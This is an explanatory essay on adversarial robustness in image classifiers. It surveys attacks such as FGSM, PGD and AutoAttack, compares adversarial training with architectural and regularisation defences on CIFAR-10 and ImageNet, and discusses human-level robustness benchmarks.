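# Can a neural network's architecture make it robust to adversarial examples without adversarial training?

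## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. Its answer is the category with the highest score. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows as the probability the network assigns to the correct label shrinks.

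Networks trained this way are accurate on ordinary photographs but easy to fool. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration. A network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a faint, carefully computed pattern is added, it labels the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two pictures look alike to a person. The altered picture is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it.

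The usual remedy is adversarial training, which means attacking the network throughout its training and teaching it to classify the attacked images correctly. This is only partly effective and takes a lot of computation, so researchers have long hoped that a network's architecture could make it robust instead.

### Threat models

Measuring robustness requires a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The most studied case uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1.

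The attacker is usually held to a perturbation budget ε of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value. All 3,072 values may change, but none by more than about 3% of the full brightness range. A common alternative is a budget of 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change. A change can meet either limit and exceed the other. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over 0.5, while changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.5 meets the ℓ2 limit but is about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ limit allows.

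The standard threat model also gives the attacker full access to the network, including its weights. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks someone has tried.

### Why small changes can add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the weakness comes from networks behaving too much like linear functions. The arithmetic is short. Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of its 3,072 inputs, w · x, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. Adding a change δ to the image moves the score by w · δ. To lower the score as far as the budget permits, the attacker moves each value by 8/255 in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. Every term then pushes the same way, and the total is

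3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

Now let coin tosses pick the signs. Each value still moves by 8/255, but the terms mostly cancel, and the typical movement (one standard deviation) is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

If the correct class leads by 0.5, the deliberate change easily flips the prediction, while the random change would flip it only in a 29-standard-deviation event. The deliberate change has √3,072, or about 55, times the typical effect of the random one. This ratio increases with image size, because the effect of the deliberate change grows with the number of inputs, while the typical effect of the random change grows only with the square root of that number.

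This explains why networks that classify images correctly despite camera noise can still fail under an attack of the same size, and why training on noisy images is a poor defence. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on noisy images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about the same as a network with no defence.

The example is simplified, because real networks are only roughly linear, and only near a given image. The clean score is also a sum over 3,072 terms, so the arithmetic doesn't explain why training should leave the correct class with a lead of 0.5 rather than 5. It also doesn't show that the weakness is inevitable. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image and still separates the classes, but ordinary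 training doesn't require the network to learn such a function.

### From one gradient step to many

The linear picture suggests a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the correct label. Backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to work out how each weight affects the loss, works equally well for the pixels, and gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The attacker throws away the sizes in that gradient, keeps the signs, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

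x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y)).

Here f is the network, y the correct label and L the loss. This perturbation is exactly the worst case for a linear classifier, and often a good guess at the worst case for a neural network. With a large perturbation budget on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise one network's error rate to 89.4%.

Because a network bends, the best direction at the original image may not be the best direction a short way off. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and checking the gradient again at each one:

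1. Start at the image, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Wherever a value has strayed more than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit, and keep all values within the valid pixel range.
4. Repeat from the second step.

*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses typical PGD settings for CIFAR-10, with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Four steps are enough to move a pixel value to the limit of the budget, so the other six allow the attack to change direction. PGD finds a high point of the loss but not necessarily the highest, so an image may have an adversarial example nearby even when PGD fails to find one.

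### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. Formally, it looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

For each training image xᵢ, the inner maximization finds the permitted change δᵢ that increases the loss most. The outer minimization chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so each round of training runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the resulting images. The attacks must be recomputed each round because adversarial examples made for earlier weights are a poor test of the current ones.

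Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples made with FGSM and cut its error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although they measured this with the same one-step attack they had used in training. Madry and colleagues switched to PGD in work published in 2018, and most later methods build on theirs. Much of the progress since then has come from more training data. In a comparison by Huang and colleagues, one mid-sized network reaches 63.35% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when its training includes a million synthetic images from a diffusion model (a type of image generator), and 67.31% with 20 million images and a longer training run.

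### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so comparisons between defences should use the same one. Most researchers use AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and variety of attacks.

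- The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the usual cross-entropy loss.
- The second is Auto-PGD again, but aimed at particular wrong classes and run on a different loss, a ratio of differences between scores. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so a network cannot blunt the attack merely by having very large scores.
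- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, and then compares its size with the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. In *RobustBench*, the documentation of the main public leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues run the two Auto-PGD attacks against an adversarially trained network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classifies 46 of the images correctly. The first attack fools it on 19 of those, and the second on one of the remaining 27, leaving a robust accuracy of 52%. A plain PGD attack on the same images had left it at 58%.

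The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only networks that generally have non-zero gradients, classify without randomness and contain no optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder to run. AutoAttack can still overestimate a network's robustness, so RobustBench ranks entries by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry, from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), adds an operator to an adversarially trained network to suppress small variations of internal features around their average. The modified network scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but an attack adapted to the operator lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's 73.71%.

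### The results to match

A very large WideResNet, a type of convolutional network, ranks first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it in 2024 with 300 million synthetic images. The leaderboard has no entries newer than 2024, and higher scores exist outside it. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports the highest CIFAR-10 score, from a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and computes relations between them. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is 4/255. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), reports the best result there, from a transformer with a billion parameters trained on more than a billion captioned web images.

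| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Network and training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, adversarial training, first on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Vision transformer, adversarial training (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, standard training | 76.52% | 0.0% |
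| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L transformer, adversarial training, first in the list of Croce and colleagues | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Vision transformer, adversarial training (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

On the CIFAR-10 list, the known gains in robustness have come mainly from adversarial training rather than architecture. A WideResNet-28-10 scores 0.0% after standard training and 67.31% after a good adversarial recipe. Changing the architecture while keeping the recipe has done far less: a redesigned WideResNet-70-16 scores 71.07%, compared with 70.69% for the plain one. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer, with a third as many parameters, reaches 71.31% after the same number of training epochs. These redesigns were meant to help adversarial training, not replace it, so they do not settle what a more drastic constraint could achieve.

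### Why look for an alternative

The most obvious reason is that adversarial training takes much more computation. Ten PGD steps require ten extra forward and backward passes through the network before each weight update. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. They made their own billion-image run practical by starting with shrunken images and weak attacks. They estimate that using full resolution and full-strength attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

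Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinarily trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 on ImageNet. About half of the matches across all the datasets are approximate, but the CIFAR-10 loss is similar (7.9 points) when only exact matches are counted. These averages include models going back to 2018 and probably overstate the loss from the best current recipes. The WideResNet-28-10 above, trained with 20 million synthetic images, loses only 2.3 points. Still, the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5%, and no robust network is near that.

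Then there are attacks that the training did not include. Huang and colleagues list a WideResNet-70-16 trained against ℓ∞ attacks that keeps 69.78% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5. The same architecture trained against ℓ2 attacks keeps 84.97%, according to Croce and colleagues. Scale seems to narrow this gap without closing it. Wang and colleagues' largest network, trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, holds 70.4% under ℓ2 attacks of size 2 but 46.7% under ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. Protection against attackers need not carry over to bad weather either. In a test on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog, Croce and colleagues found that a standard network got 74.4% right and three adversarially trained ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. (Averaged over many kinds of corruption, they note, adversarial training does help.)

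A defence built into the layers would need no attacks during training, and it might not be tied to one kind of attack. Goodfellow and colleagues, who proposed the linear explanation, also tested radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. With no adversarial training, a shallow one misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, with low confidence in its errors, while an ordinary shallow classifier misclassified 99.9%. But the shallow radial basis function network was too simple to be a good classifier, and the deeper versions that resisted attack had high error even on their own training data. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected a basic tension between the near-linearity that makes networks easy to train and the nonlinearity that makes them resist attack.

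The question is whether a constraint that a network's layers obey whatever values the weights take can make the network robust when it is trained on unattacked images with an ordinary classification loss. The attacker has the weights and full knowledge of the constraint. Success would mean a robust accuracy of around 74% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of around 94% or better. A weaker success would be to match adversarial training as it was in 2018, represented by the PGD-trained network of Madry and colleagues, which now has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on RobustBench and a clean accuracy of 87.14%.

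## What counts as an architectural constraint

Researchers use "regularisation" for almost anything that makes a network respond more smoothly to its input. In work on adversarial examples, the term covers at least five practices, only one of which is a constraint built into the layers.

A good test of whether a constraint is architectural is whether it would still hold if the network's weights were random. Take a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. The largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector is the spectral norm of W, written ‖W‖₂. Suppose the layer stores an unrestricted matrix V but always computes with W = V/‖V‖₂. This is a hard constraint, because the layer can't increase the ℓ2 distance between two inputs whatever nonzero value V takes in training. The other four practices don't guarantee this.

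| Practice | Example | Where the effect comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | The layer computes Vx/‖V‖₂ | The layer's formula, for any V |
| Soft penalty on weights or activations | Minimise L + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wₗ‖₂² over all layers l | The training loss |
| Penalty on input gradients | Minimise L + λ‖∇ₓL‖₁ | The training loss, at each training image |
| Noise in training | Minimise the average of L(f(x + η), y) over random noise η | The training data |
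| Architecture chosen to help adversarial training | Swap the activation function, then train on attacked images | Mostly the attacked images |

Here L is the classification loss and λ sets the strength of a penalty. The defence in the noise row is the weakest of the five, because random changes mostly cancel out while an attacker's changes add up.

### Parseval networks: a soft penalty

Hard constraints and soft penalties are easy to confuse because soft penalties are often meant to encourage the same property that a hard constraint guarantees. In *Parseval Networks*, Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017) aimed to give every hidden layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. These constants multiply along a chain of layers, so ten layers that can each double a distance can together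 stretch it by a factor of 1,024.

Their method pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality, since an orthogonal matrix leaves lengths unchanged. The penalty is

R(W) = (β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

which is zero when W is orthogonal. Minimising it fully after every training step would cost too much, so they take a single step:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

Each update replaces every stretching factor s of the matrix with s + βs(1 − s²), which moves it towards 1. With the CIFAR setting of β = 0.0003, a factor of 2 becomes 1.9982. This change is small, but it happens at every training step, and after training the factors cluster tightly around 1. But the updates don't guarantee this, and small excesses multiply across layers, so 28 layers with a factor of 1.1 each would allow a total stretch of about 14.

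Parseval networks also contain a hard constraint. They take a weighted average of the two branches that an ordinary residual network adds together. After every step, the training procedure resets the averaging weights so that they are non-negative and sum to exactly 1.

The measured benefit was small. Cisse and colleagues attacked wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 with one-step FGSM, using perturbations whose L2 norm was about 2.2% of the image's. For comparison, changing every value of a mid-grey image by 8/255 gives 6.3%. Accuracy under attack was 67.21% for the ordinary network, 69.10% for the Parseval network, and 84.87% for an ordinary network trained on FGSM examples. FGSM is a weak attack, so these figures probably overstate the robustness of all three networks. However, the smaller fully connected Parseval networks in the same paper did match adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

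A further drawback of a penalty on weight matrices is that it limits steepness everywhere, even where steepness is harmless, as Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*. An ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat around the images of each class and change steeply in the empty space between classes, so it would be better to penalise steepness only where there are images.

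### Gradient-norm regularisation

Penalising the input gradient does this. If the loss were exactly linear around an image, the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε would be the FGSM one, and the loss would rise to

L(x) + ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁,

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Making that sum small should therefore make the image hard to attack.

Early results for input gradient regularization were mixed. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained this way resisted adversarial examples made for other networks, which is an easier test than a direct attack. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019), by Finlay and Oberman, reported results competitive with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing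 Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, were the first to show competitive results on ImageNet, using a modern vision transformer, Swin-B.

They took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 100 more epochs on unattacked images, with the gradient penalty added to the loss. The comparison network was adversarially trained with three-step PGD. They tested their network with AutoAttack under the standard ImageNet threat model, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

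| Training of Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The gradient penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with 63% of the computation. It needs five passes through the network per batch because training must differentiate through the gradient calculation. Standard training needs two passes, and three-step adversarial training needs eight.

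The method fails with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Shrinking the input gradient during training requires computing how that gradient changes with the weights. In a ReLU network, part of the change comes from units switching on or off, and a jump has no useful derivative. GeLU is a similar function whose slope changes smoothly. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied the penalty to a ResNet-50, robust accuracy was 6.82% with ReLU and 30.00% with GeLU. Under adversarial training, the same swap made little difference (31.60% with ReLU and 32.64% with GeLU).

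The robustness looks real. Doubling the attack's iterations raised its success rate by only 0.02 points, and accuracy falls towards zero as the budget grows, as it should. Examples made for the adversarially trained network were less effective than a direct attack, leaving 63.59% accuracy rather than 54%. But the team ran these checks itself and relied more on AutoAttack's variety than on an attack designed for this defence, so an independent attack would be more convincing.

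The CIFAR-10 results are less impressive. At 8/255, a small residual network reached 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty and 42.05% with three-step adversarial training, though the penalised network had much better clean accuracy (77.74% against 69.81%). Both robust accuracies are below the 44.04% of Madry and colleagues' 2018 network and far below today's 74%.

The activation function is part of the architecture, and changing it added 23 points. But Swin-B already has smooth activations and still scores 0.00% after standard training, so the robustness comes from the penalty, which smooth activations allow to work.

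A side experiment by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues comes closer to an architectural idea. They noticed that the gradients of robust networks concentrate on the edges in an image. They trained a network to align its gradients with edges, without penalising the size of the gradients, and it reached 35.02% robust accuracy. They suggest that an architecture built to rely on edges might be robust after ordinary training, but they didn't build one.

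### Is a gradient penalty one-step adversarial training?

For very small budgets, yes. Adversarial training with FGSM often averages the loss on the clean image and on the attacked one. Using the linear approximation above, that average is

½[L(x) + L(x + δ)] ≈ L(x) + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁,

which is the ordinary loss plus a gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove the general version, in which each attack norm has its own matching penalty. Roth and colleagues extend the link to multi-step attacks. They prove that a form of PGD training, which penalises the difference between a network's clean and attacked scores, is equivalent to penalising the most that the network amplifies any small change at that image. The equivalence relies on the network being linear around the image.

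At practical budgets, training with the gradient penalty and training with FGSM give different results. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained Swin-B with FGSM, and its robustness collapsed partway through training. At epoch 57 it classified 52% of FGSM-attacked images correctly but only 9.78% under a 100-step PGD attack. This is a known failure of one-step training, in which the network learns a loss surface where the single step reaches a harmless point but worse points remain nearby. Training with the gradient penalty doesn't use that step, and the network trained this way did not collapse.

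The penalty is also limited, because it controls the size of the gradient only at the image itself. The two robust networks in the table have almost the same average gradient size on clean images, but the gradient grows faster in the penalised network as an attack moves away from the image. This fits the gap in the table, which widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255.

So I would describe gradient-norm regularisation as a close relative of adversarial training that happens not to construct adversarial examples.

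A method that leaves the architecture unchanged and relies on an extra term in the classification loss does not count as an architectural constraint, even where it makes the network robust.

### Low-rank Householder expansions

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, go further and also avoid input gradients. Their penalty uses directions read from the network's activations.

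The construction starts by writing the output of a ReLU layer as ½(z + |z|), where z is the vector of values entering the layer. Since z and |z| have the same length, |z| is a reflection of z, given by |z| = (I − 2vvᵀ)z, where v is the unit vector along z − |z|. The output is therefore (I − vvᵀ)z, so for this input the ReLU layer removes the component of z along v. Doing this at every layer and multiplying out splits the network into a part with no activations and a correction that depends on only a few input directions. In the paper's MNIST network, the correction depends on seven directions in the 784-dimensional input space.

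Attacks depend heavily on those seven directions. An AutoAttack run fooled the undefended network on 28.01% of digits. When Johnson and Rim deleted the seven directions from the perturbations, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Deleting seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%.

For training, they take what each ReLU removed and pass it through the later layers with the activations switched off. This gives a vector φₗ of changes to the class scores. The penalty is

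Σₗ L(f(x) + γφₗ, ŷ),

where ŷ is the label the network currently predicts and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. It discourages weights for which these changes would alter the prediction. An epoch costs about as much as one with 2.8 PGD steps, or 8.7 times less than 40-step adversarial training.

The budgets below are relative, meaning the ℓ2 length of the change is divided by that of the image. The entries are accuracies in per cent under AutoAttack.

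| Relative ℓ2 budget | No defence | Householder penalty | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.17 | 99.16 |
| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

Johnson and Rim emphasise that their penalty matches 40-step training up to a budget of 0.012. That is weak evidence, because at 0.012 the undefended network misclassifies only about ten more digits in 10,000 than the network trained with the penalty. Larger budgets are more informative. At 0.100, the penalty gives about three quarters of the improvement from 40-step training, which is a good result for the computation it requires. But it transfers poorly to ℓ∞ attacks. At a budget of 0.15, its accuracy is 12.57%, against 47.76% for 40-step training.

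These results are all on MNIST, where even simple methods do well. The method derives its directions from the network's structure but doesn't restrict that structure. Every layer can still take any weights, so this too is a soft penalty.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs neither adversarial training nor special layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out the standard version in 2019. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise to each, runs them through an ordinary network, and returns the most common predicted class.

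The vote comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. The reason is that moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies. After a small move the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't shift by much, whatever the network does. The share of test images that a classifier gets right with such a proof covering the whole budget is its certified accuracy.

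Each certified prediction takes many passes through the network because the method has to estimate the true vote share from a large sample. The network also has to recognise noisy images, which usually means training it on them.

The guarantee works much better against ℓ2 attacks than ℓ∞ ones. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74. With noise of σ = 0.25, the guarantee covers a change that large only if the network misclassifies no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. With σ = 1, classifying 96% of the copies correctly would be enough, but noise as large as the full brightness range would obscure most small photographs.

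Smoothing is the hardest case to classify. It passes the random-weights test because the limit on how fast the votes can shift holds for any network. But that limit comes from averaging over noise at prediction time, not from the layers, which are ordinary. Smoothing shows that robustness is possible without adversarial training, at least against small ℓ2 changes, but not that a network's layers can provide it in a single pass.

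### Better architectures for adversarial training

Many researchers change the network's layers but still use adversarial training. Early findings conflicted, with some researchers finding, for example, that adjusting depth and width improved robustness and others finding no clear relationship. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) tried to settle these disputes for residual networks by testing design choices on ImageNet as well as CIFAR.

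"Robust Principles: Architectural Design Principles for Adversarially Robust CNNs" recommends networks that are deeper and narrower than the usual ResNet-50, with overlapping filters in the first stage instead of separate patches, smooth activations, and small blocks that reweight channels. These changes raised AutoAttack accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points on CIFAR and 4 to 9 on ImageNet, where a ResNet-101 went from 39.78% to 46.26%.

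More recent work looks closely at the activation function. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, used a family of smooth functions with adjustable curvature. One member is

σ(x) = x/(1 + e^(−αx)),

whose second derivative peaks at α/2. Raising α makes the bend at zero sharper. Across several networks and training methods, robust accuracy was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, a ResNet-18 reached 54.79% with a peak of 7, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 51.69% for GeLU.

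Their explanation is that a function with too little curvature makes the network nearly linear, while too much makes the loss change sharply as the weights move, which tends to hurt performance on new images. Peak curvature can't fully explain the results, though. Among the standard smooth functions they tested, ELU has the highest peak (1.0) and the lowest robust accuracy (43.11%). They ran each setting only once, so small differences may be noise.

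Add-on modules give gains of a similar size. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) insert a module that rescales a network's channels and train it with two extra loss terms. This raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. The gain was 9.5 points under a 20-step PGD attack, so much of the apparent improvement disappeared under the stronger AutoAttack.

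These gains are useful, but they don't show that architecture can replace adversarial training. Every network in these comparisons was trained on attacked images, and a design can score higher because it makes that training easier or gives the network more capacity. To test whether architecture is enough, researchers would need to train the improved design on clean images and then attack it. Yu and colleagues trained their networks on clean images, but to measure clean accuracy and the sharpness of the loss, not robustness.

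A theoretical result also casts doubt on whether rearranging standard components is enough to make a network robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, for a wide range of standard networks with ordinary random starting weights, vulnerability to small input changes grows with the square root of the number of input values, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. In their experiments, this dependence persisted after standard training. They conclude that avoiding it through architecture would probably require new kinds of network modules.

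## What human-level robustness means and how it is measured

Researchers usually judge a network's robustness against human vision, because people barely notice perturbations that cut an ordinary classifier's accuracy to zero. But "human-level robustness" can refer to two standards.

Human-level robustness can be judged by two standards. Under the clean-accuracy standard, a network has to classify unmodified images as well as people do, and its robust accuracy counts only if it does. Under the same-images standard, a network has to score as well on attacked images as people score on those same images. A network can match people on clean images and still do far worse than they do on attacked ones, so a claim of human-level robustness is hard to interpret unless its author says which standard applies.

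### Human accuracy on clean images

Humans correctly label about 94% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. For *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Ho-Phuoc (2018) had 60 students label the 10,000 test images. Each student practised on training images and then labelled 1,000 test images with no time limit, so every test image got six answers. The students' average accuracy was 93.91% (± 1.52).

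People fall short of 100% partly because some photographs are hard to make out at 32 × 32 pixels. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected 511,400 labels for the CIFAR-10 test images, about 51 per image, and people disagreed about some of the images. CIFAR-10 allows only one correct label per image, so guessing "dog" for a blurred cat counts as an error.

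Adversarially trained networks can already match people on clean images. The network at the top of RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, well within the human range, but its robust accuracy is 20 points lower.

A comparison between two defences is fair only if their clean accuracy is similar, because many methods can trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. TRADES, a common loss for adversarial training, penalises predictions that change under attack, and a number β sets the weight of that penalty. Raising β tends to increase robust accuracy and reduce clean accuracy. One defence can therefore have higher robust accuracy than another merely because its developers chose a higher β.

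In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' tests on small CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training gave higher robust accuracy and the gradient penalty gave higher clean accuracy, so the results don't show which method is better. To find out, one would have to strengthen the penalty until its clean accuracy fell to that of adversarial training, then compare robust accuracy again.

### How far adversarial training could go

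In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how far more computation could improve robustness. They adversarially trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generators of varying quality, measured by FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that would be zero for a perfect generator.

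They then fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate the loss on attacked test images to the resources used in training. The main one is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The fit supplies the other constants, and B and E also depend on FID. The two fractions shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is a floor that no amount of growth removes, although better images lower it.

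Within the range of the experiments, the laws accurately predicted the loss on two datasets that the team had left out of the fit. They also implied that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, reached 70.69%. The team then used more computation to train the network that leads RobustBench, at 73.71%.

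Even with perfect synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy would plateau near 90%, based on a fitted floor of about 0.5. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. Training their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion.

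I trust the plateau less than the short-range predictions because it is partly built into the formula. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a simpler law with no floor. For one of the better generators, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations, while the two laws with floors predict 0.61 and 0.63. All the laws describe one family of networks and one training recipe, so they don't limit what a different architecture could achieve. The team concludes that progress will need better architectures and more efficient training.

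### How well people do on the same attacked images

To find out why perfect robustness looked unattainable, the team examined the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked images, rated their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

The human labellers got about 64% of the attacked images right on average, 25% lower than on the clean versions. GPT-4 got 44.12%. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of its four labellers chose the original label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid because they no longer showed a recognisable example of their labelled class. For 39% of the invalid images, most labellers made the same wrong choice as the network. The rest were too ambiguous to identify.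 Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

Bartoldson and colleagues put average human accuracy on the full set of attacked images at 90.46%. The calculation is

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.46%,

where 1,675 is the average number of images that the people got right out of the 2,629. The other 7,371 are the images that the network classified correctly under attack. The estimate assumes that people would get every one of these right, although the labellers never classified them.

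This assumption is generous, since people get about 6% of even the clean test images wrong. If they also got 6% of the 7,371 wrong, their overall score would be about 86%. The true figure is probably in between, because images that a network classifies correctly under attack are likely easier than average. Bartoldson and colleagues describe their figure as an upper bound.

The count of invalid images has a similar weakness. The 2,629 images include about 632 test images that the network gets wrong before any attack. The validity rule applies only to the attacked version of each image, so some of the 727 invalid images may have been unrecognisable before the attack.

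The human score of 90.46% is close to the predicted plateau near 90%, which is suggestive but could be a coincidence. The attack also targeted the network rather than the people. An attacker who could compute gradients through a human brain might reduce human accuracy much further, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness in the sense that 73.71% measures the network's.

Other evidence also suggests a ceiling below 100%. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used the labels from Peterson and colleagues to score how doubtful each clean image is:

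uncertainty = 1 − (share choosing the official label) + (largest share choosing any other label).

An image scores 0 if everyone agrees with its official label, 1 if people split evenly between two labels, and 2 if everyone thinks it is mislabelled. Leading classifiers make a disproportionate share of their errors on images with doubtful labels. Assuming that future classifiers would make such errors at a similar rate, Zhang and Evans estimated a maximum robust accuracy well below earlier estimates that ignored labels. The limit depends on that assumption, so it wouldn't apply to a classifier that made fewer errors.

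### Can small perturbations change what people see?

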